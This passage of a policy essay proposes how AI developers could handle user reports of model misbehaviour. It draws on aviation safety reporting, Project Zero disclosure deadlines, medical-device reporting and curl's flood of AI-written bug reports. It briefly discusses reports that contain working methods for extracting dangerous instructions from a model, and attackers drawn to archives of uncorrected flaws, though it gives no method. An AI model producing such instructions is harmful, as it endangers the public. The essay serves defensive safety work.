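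Software fixes often miss part of the problem. Google Project Zero has several times found that a company's first fix was incomplete or created a new flaw. Stenberg writes that as soon as curl announces fixes, researchers use AI tools to look for similar mistakes that the fixes missed.

Replaying an archive of 5,000 reports 150 times each would take 750,000 runs, and a developer that updates its model every week could not reasonably do that for every update. Replaying each report ten times would take 50,000 runs, and ten replays have a 98 percent chance of showing a behaviour that occurs in one attempt out of three. Staff could reserve the full 150 replays for reports that resemble the fault they have just corrected.

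### Warn users before the cause is known

The Bureau took about six months to tell the submarine forces about the first signs of the depth error. US airlines had a similar communication failure in 1974. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

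Once a developer has confirmed a fault, it should publish the symptoms, the affected versions and any temporary remedy.

An early warning may be wrong or incomplete, as the Bureau's notice of a four-foot error was, so it should state the limits of what the developer knows and the date of the next update. Developers also have to avoid sending too many warnings, because people will stop reading them.

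### Require evidence of user error

According to the story Matthews quotes, Walker found no fault in a submarine crew's procedures and then blamed the crews for all the torpedo problems. A developer should close a report as "user error" only if someone has named the mistake and shown that the failure disappears without it. Otherwise staff should record the cause as unknown.

This rule will leave many reports unexplained, including some in which the user really was at fault. Developers may reasonably object that they cannot always prove that the user made a mistake, especially when the user withholds part of the conversation. But the rule allows them to stop investigating and set the report aside for lack of evidence. If similar reports arrive later, there will be no false explanation on file for anyone to repeat.

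### Answer the reporter

Crews waited about four months for the Bureau's first formal answer, and by then captains had reasons to share their fixes privately. A useful reply to a report of AI misbehaviour includes a reference number, the decision, the reason for it and the evidence that would reopen the case.

Five minutes on each of 10,000 reports comes to about 830 hours, or a week's work for 21 people. Most replies would have to be automatic, with personal answers for the reports that staff escalate. A detailed explanation could also help an attacker improve a method that had failed, so some replies should be brief.

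Contacting the people involved quickly can also preserve evidence. The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, notify people involved in near-collisions while the relevant data still exist. A chatbot user who hears from the developer within a day may still have a record of the conversation.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

After the TWA crash, the FAA paid for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976, but asked NASA to run it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, by the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as explaining that people would not trust a system run by the agency that could punish them.

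According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter as proof of the report and destroys its own record of who sent it.

Pilots have a strong reason to report their own mistakes, because those who unintentionally break a rule and report it within ten days normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or anyone the FAA has penalised in the previous five years. Submarine captains had no such protection, and some hid their torpedoes' depth settings. An AI developer could similarly promise not to close the account of a user who, while reporting a fault, admits to unintentionally breaking its terms.

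NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 408 each working day. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order recipients to act on an alert, but some do. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could misread in bad weather.

NASA also credits the reports with helping to shape a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments. But it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The evidence shows that the reports led to corrections, but not how much safer they made flying.

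The collision near Washington, which killed 67 people, showed the limits of collecting reports. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two routes near the airport had come within 1,000 feet of aeroplanes 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that local controllers had raised concerns and the FAA had not acted on their recommendations.

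According to the Washington Examiner, the FAA had mostly reviewed these encounters one at a time, to see whether anyone had broken a rule. "The pattern was missed," an investigator told the board. She added that managers often discouraged staff from filing reports because reports made their facility look bad. Aviation had several good ways of collecting warnings, but no rule requiring the FAA to act once enough had accumulated.

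### Deadlines in software security

For more than a decade, the researchers who later formed Project Zero let software companies decide when to publish a flaw. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Project Zero now gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw. If the company meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, though it may allow 14 more days if a fix is almost ready.

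By July 2025, companies had met the deadline for 95.5 percent of the flaws Project Zero reported, and one company was responding 40 percent faster than before. These are the best figures for any of the three models, but Google is assessing its own policy, and companies may have improved over those years anyway. Project Zero also acknowledges that some companies handle its reports before reports that have no deadline, so part of its success may come from companies delaying other people's reports.

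A 90-day deadline starting from the *Sargo*'s attacks would have expired on 24 March 1942, six days before Blandy acknowledged even a four-foot error. The Navy could not have announced the defect in wartime, but it could have set a deadline for telling its own captains. AI developers may need more than 90 days to retrain a model, so their deadline should be for making a decision and warning users, and the correction can come later.

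### Late and missing reports on medical devices

American manufacturers of medical devices must by law report injuries, deaths and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) describes a study of the agency's database, MAUDE. More than a million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, nearly 30 percent of the total, were late or lacked valid dates.

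HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025) states that 9.1 percent of reports arrived after 180 days and that a few manufacturers sent most of the late reports. According to MedTech Dive, reports also often class deaths as injuries or malfunctions. A regulator that looked first at reported deaths would miss these misclassified deaths.

MAUDE cannot show how often a device fails, because reporting is voluntary for clinicians and patients and is known to be incomplete. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial that calls for active surveillance using data from routine care. For an AI developer, the equivalent is to review a random sample of conversations.

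The medical system offers the weakest evidence of the three. It shows that a legal duty can produce many reports without making them prompt or accurate.

### What happened when curl was flooded with reports

All seven rules take people's time, and AI has made reports much easier to write. In 2025 the curl project received so many worthless AI-written reports that it closed its bug bounty at the end of January 2026.

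Stenberg had tried other measures first, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, though not well enough.

Worthless reports then largely stopped, but the total number of reports rose. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that from March, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all written with some help from AI. About 15 or 16 percent described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Ending the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but it does not explain why the others found more real flaws. Stenberg, posting as bagder, wrote instead that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

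The better reports made more work because a maintainer can reject a false report and move on, whereas a real vulnerability needs a fix, a test and a public notice. In May, Stenberg said he was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Willison, 2026). Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 18 May 2026 mentions 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as curl once received in two months.

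curl then refused all vulnerability reports for July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, recalls that the maintainers felt relief within days and that no emergency arose. Nor did a backlog. *Daniel's week* for 8 August counts seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of them a real vulnerability of low severity.

The project was also lucky in its timing. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The maintainers confirmed it within hours. If the researcher had found it on 1 July, the report would have waited 33 days. The developer of a widely used AI model could not responsibly risk such a delay.

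AI can also help to sort reports, though the 2026 evidence is indirect. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which searches software for flaws, produced 45 findings about curl. Stenberg (*curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026) accepted five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the last was wrong in a way that would have created the flaw it described if curl had followed its advice. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's team accepted one.

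The results suggest that AI is better at recognising a real defect than at judging its severity, although both tools were looking for faults themselves, not judging other people's reports. People should check AI's severity ratings before using them to close a report.

### Ten thousand reports a week

Suppose a developer receives 10,000 reports a week and 1 percent are genuine. An automatic filter catches 90 percent of the genuine reports and wrongly passes 5 percent of the rest:

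genuine reports passed = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false reports passed = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

The filter passes 585 reports, of which 90 are genuine, and rejects ten other genuine reports. At half an hour per report, reading the 585 takes about 290 hours, or seven or eight people working 40 hours each. Reading all 10,000 would take 125 people working the same hours.

About 15 percent of the reports that pass are genuine, close to the share of real vulnerabilities among curl's reports. The other 85 percent are false alarms. Homendy cites a similar estimate for air traffic controllers, that 81 to 87 percent of their collision warnings are a nuisance, and warns that so many false alarms may dull their response to the critical ones. The NTSB wants the warnings to reflect how severe each conflict is, and a developer can likewise sort its 585 reports by severity.

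The ten lost reports are among the 9,415 that the filter rejected, or about one in 940. Staff cannot read every rejection, but they can estimate how many genuine reports the filter rejects by reading a random sample. If they read 200 each week, they should find about 11 genuine reports in a year. A much higher number would show that the filter was missing more than its makers believed.

### Similar reports from independent users

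The filter is 18 times as likely to pass a genuine report as a false one (0.90 against 0.05). If several independent users describe the same behaviour and all their reports pass, each one multiplies the odds that the fault is real by 18:

odds that the fault is real = (1 ÷ 99) × 18ⁿ

Here n is the number of matching reports, and 1 to 99 are the odds before filtering.

| Matching reports that pass | Chance that the fault is real | Reasonable response |
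|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 percent | Read it when time allows |
| 2 | 77 percent | Order a replay |
| 3 | 98 percent | Order a replay at once and prepare a warning |

Grouping also recovers reports that the filter would miss. The filter misses one genuine report in ten, but if its mistakes are independent, it will miss all three reports of the same fault only one time in 1,000.

This calculation holds only if the reports are independent, and they may not be. Ten reports may come from people repeating the same popular post, or from one person with several accounts. Researchers using the same AI tool can send nearly identical reports, as Stenberg has noticed at curl. The filter may also make the same mistake about every report with similar wording. If the second report copies the first, the chance stays at 15 percent. Staff should look for differences in wording, date and circumstances before they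 count reports as separate.

They should group the rejected reports too. Twenty similar rejections from unconnected users are a good reason to check the filter.

### A lower threshold for severe, rare behaviour

Waiting for a second report makes sense for a minor fault, but it could be disastrous for a severe one. A report is worth checking when:

chance that it is genuine × harm avoided > cost of checking

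Suppose a check costs $50. If the fault would cause $200 of harm, the check is worthwhile only when the report has more than a 25 percent chance of being genuine. A single report that passes the filter has a 15 percent chance, so staff can wait for a second. If the fault could cause $500,000 of harm, the check is worthwhile at any chance above 0.01 percent. A report that the filter rejects still has about ten times that chance of being genuine, so staff should read every report of severe harm, including those the filter rejects.

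Rare behaviour also produces too few reports to form groups. If a fault generates one report every four weeks on average, two will arrive in the same week only about once every nine months. A developer that waited for two reports in a week before investigating could leave a dangerous fault unexamined for most of a year.

If 200 of the 10,000 weekly reports described severe harm, reading them all would take 100 hours. Reporters may exaggerate to get attention, as they did at curl, where "every report is labeled critical", according to a complaint quoted by LWN. Developers should therefore judge severity from the behaviour described and ignore the label. This can be quick, since Stenberg says his team could promptly place over 90 percent of recent submissions below curl's two highest severity levels. Reading these reports can probably also distress people, since Majumdar and colleagues warn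 that harmful content can affect red-teamers psychologically.

### Hostile reports, private conversations and dangerous methods

Some people will send false reports to waste a developer's time, damage a competitor or force a change they want. Replaying the conversation exposes most of these reports, and limiting how many each account can send slows down mass reporting. Neither helps when the reported behaviour is real but harmless. For example, an organised group could truthfully report that a chatbot gives an accurate answer they dislike. A replay would show that the chatbot gives that answer, but someone would still have to decide whether it is a fault.

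Privacy conflicts with several of the rules. NASA protects reporters by destroying the original reports, but a developer that did this could not replay them after the next correction. It could instead store the conversation separately from the user's name, let only a few staff open it, and delete it after a fixed period unless the user agrees to longer storage. The developer could replace the original sooner with an invented version that produces the same fault. An archive of uncorrected flaws would also attract attackers, a risk Longpre and colleagues raise about storing reports centrally.

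A report may also contain a working method for getting dangerous instructions out of a model. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know whether the reporter has published the method or is about to, but only two of the 12 systems they studied include this question. If the method is already public, the developer has much less time to respond.

Developers can warn people about such a report without revealing the method. Willis (2025) announced that, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero would publish only the names of the company and product, the date of the report and the deadline. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page shows that the team was still doing this in November 2026. The practice puts some public pressure on the company to act, but gives users no workaround. For an AI model, even the subject of a report could help attackers, so the developer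 might have to omit it too.

curl has become more open about minor flaws. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked researchers to report those of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and correct them, and it keeps only the more serious ones private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, but his team could no longer handle them all alone.
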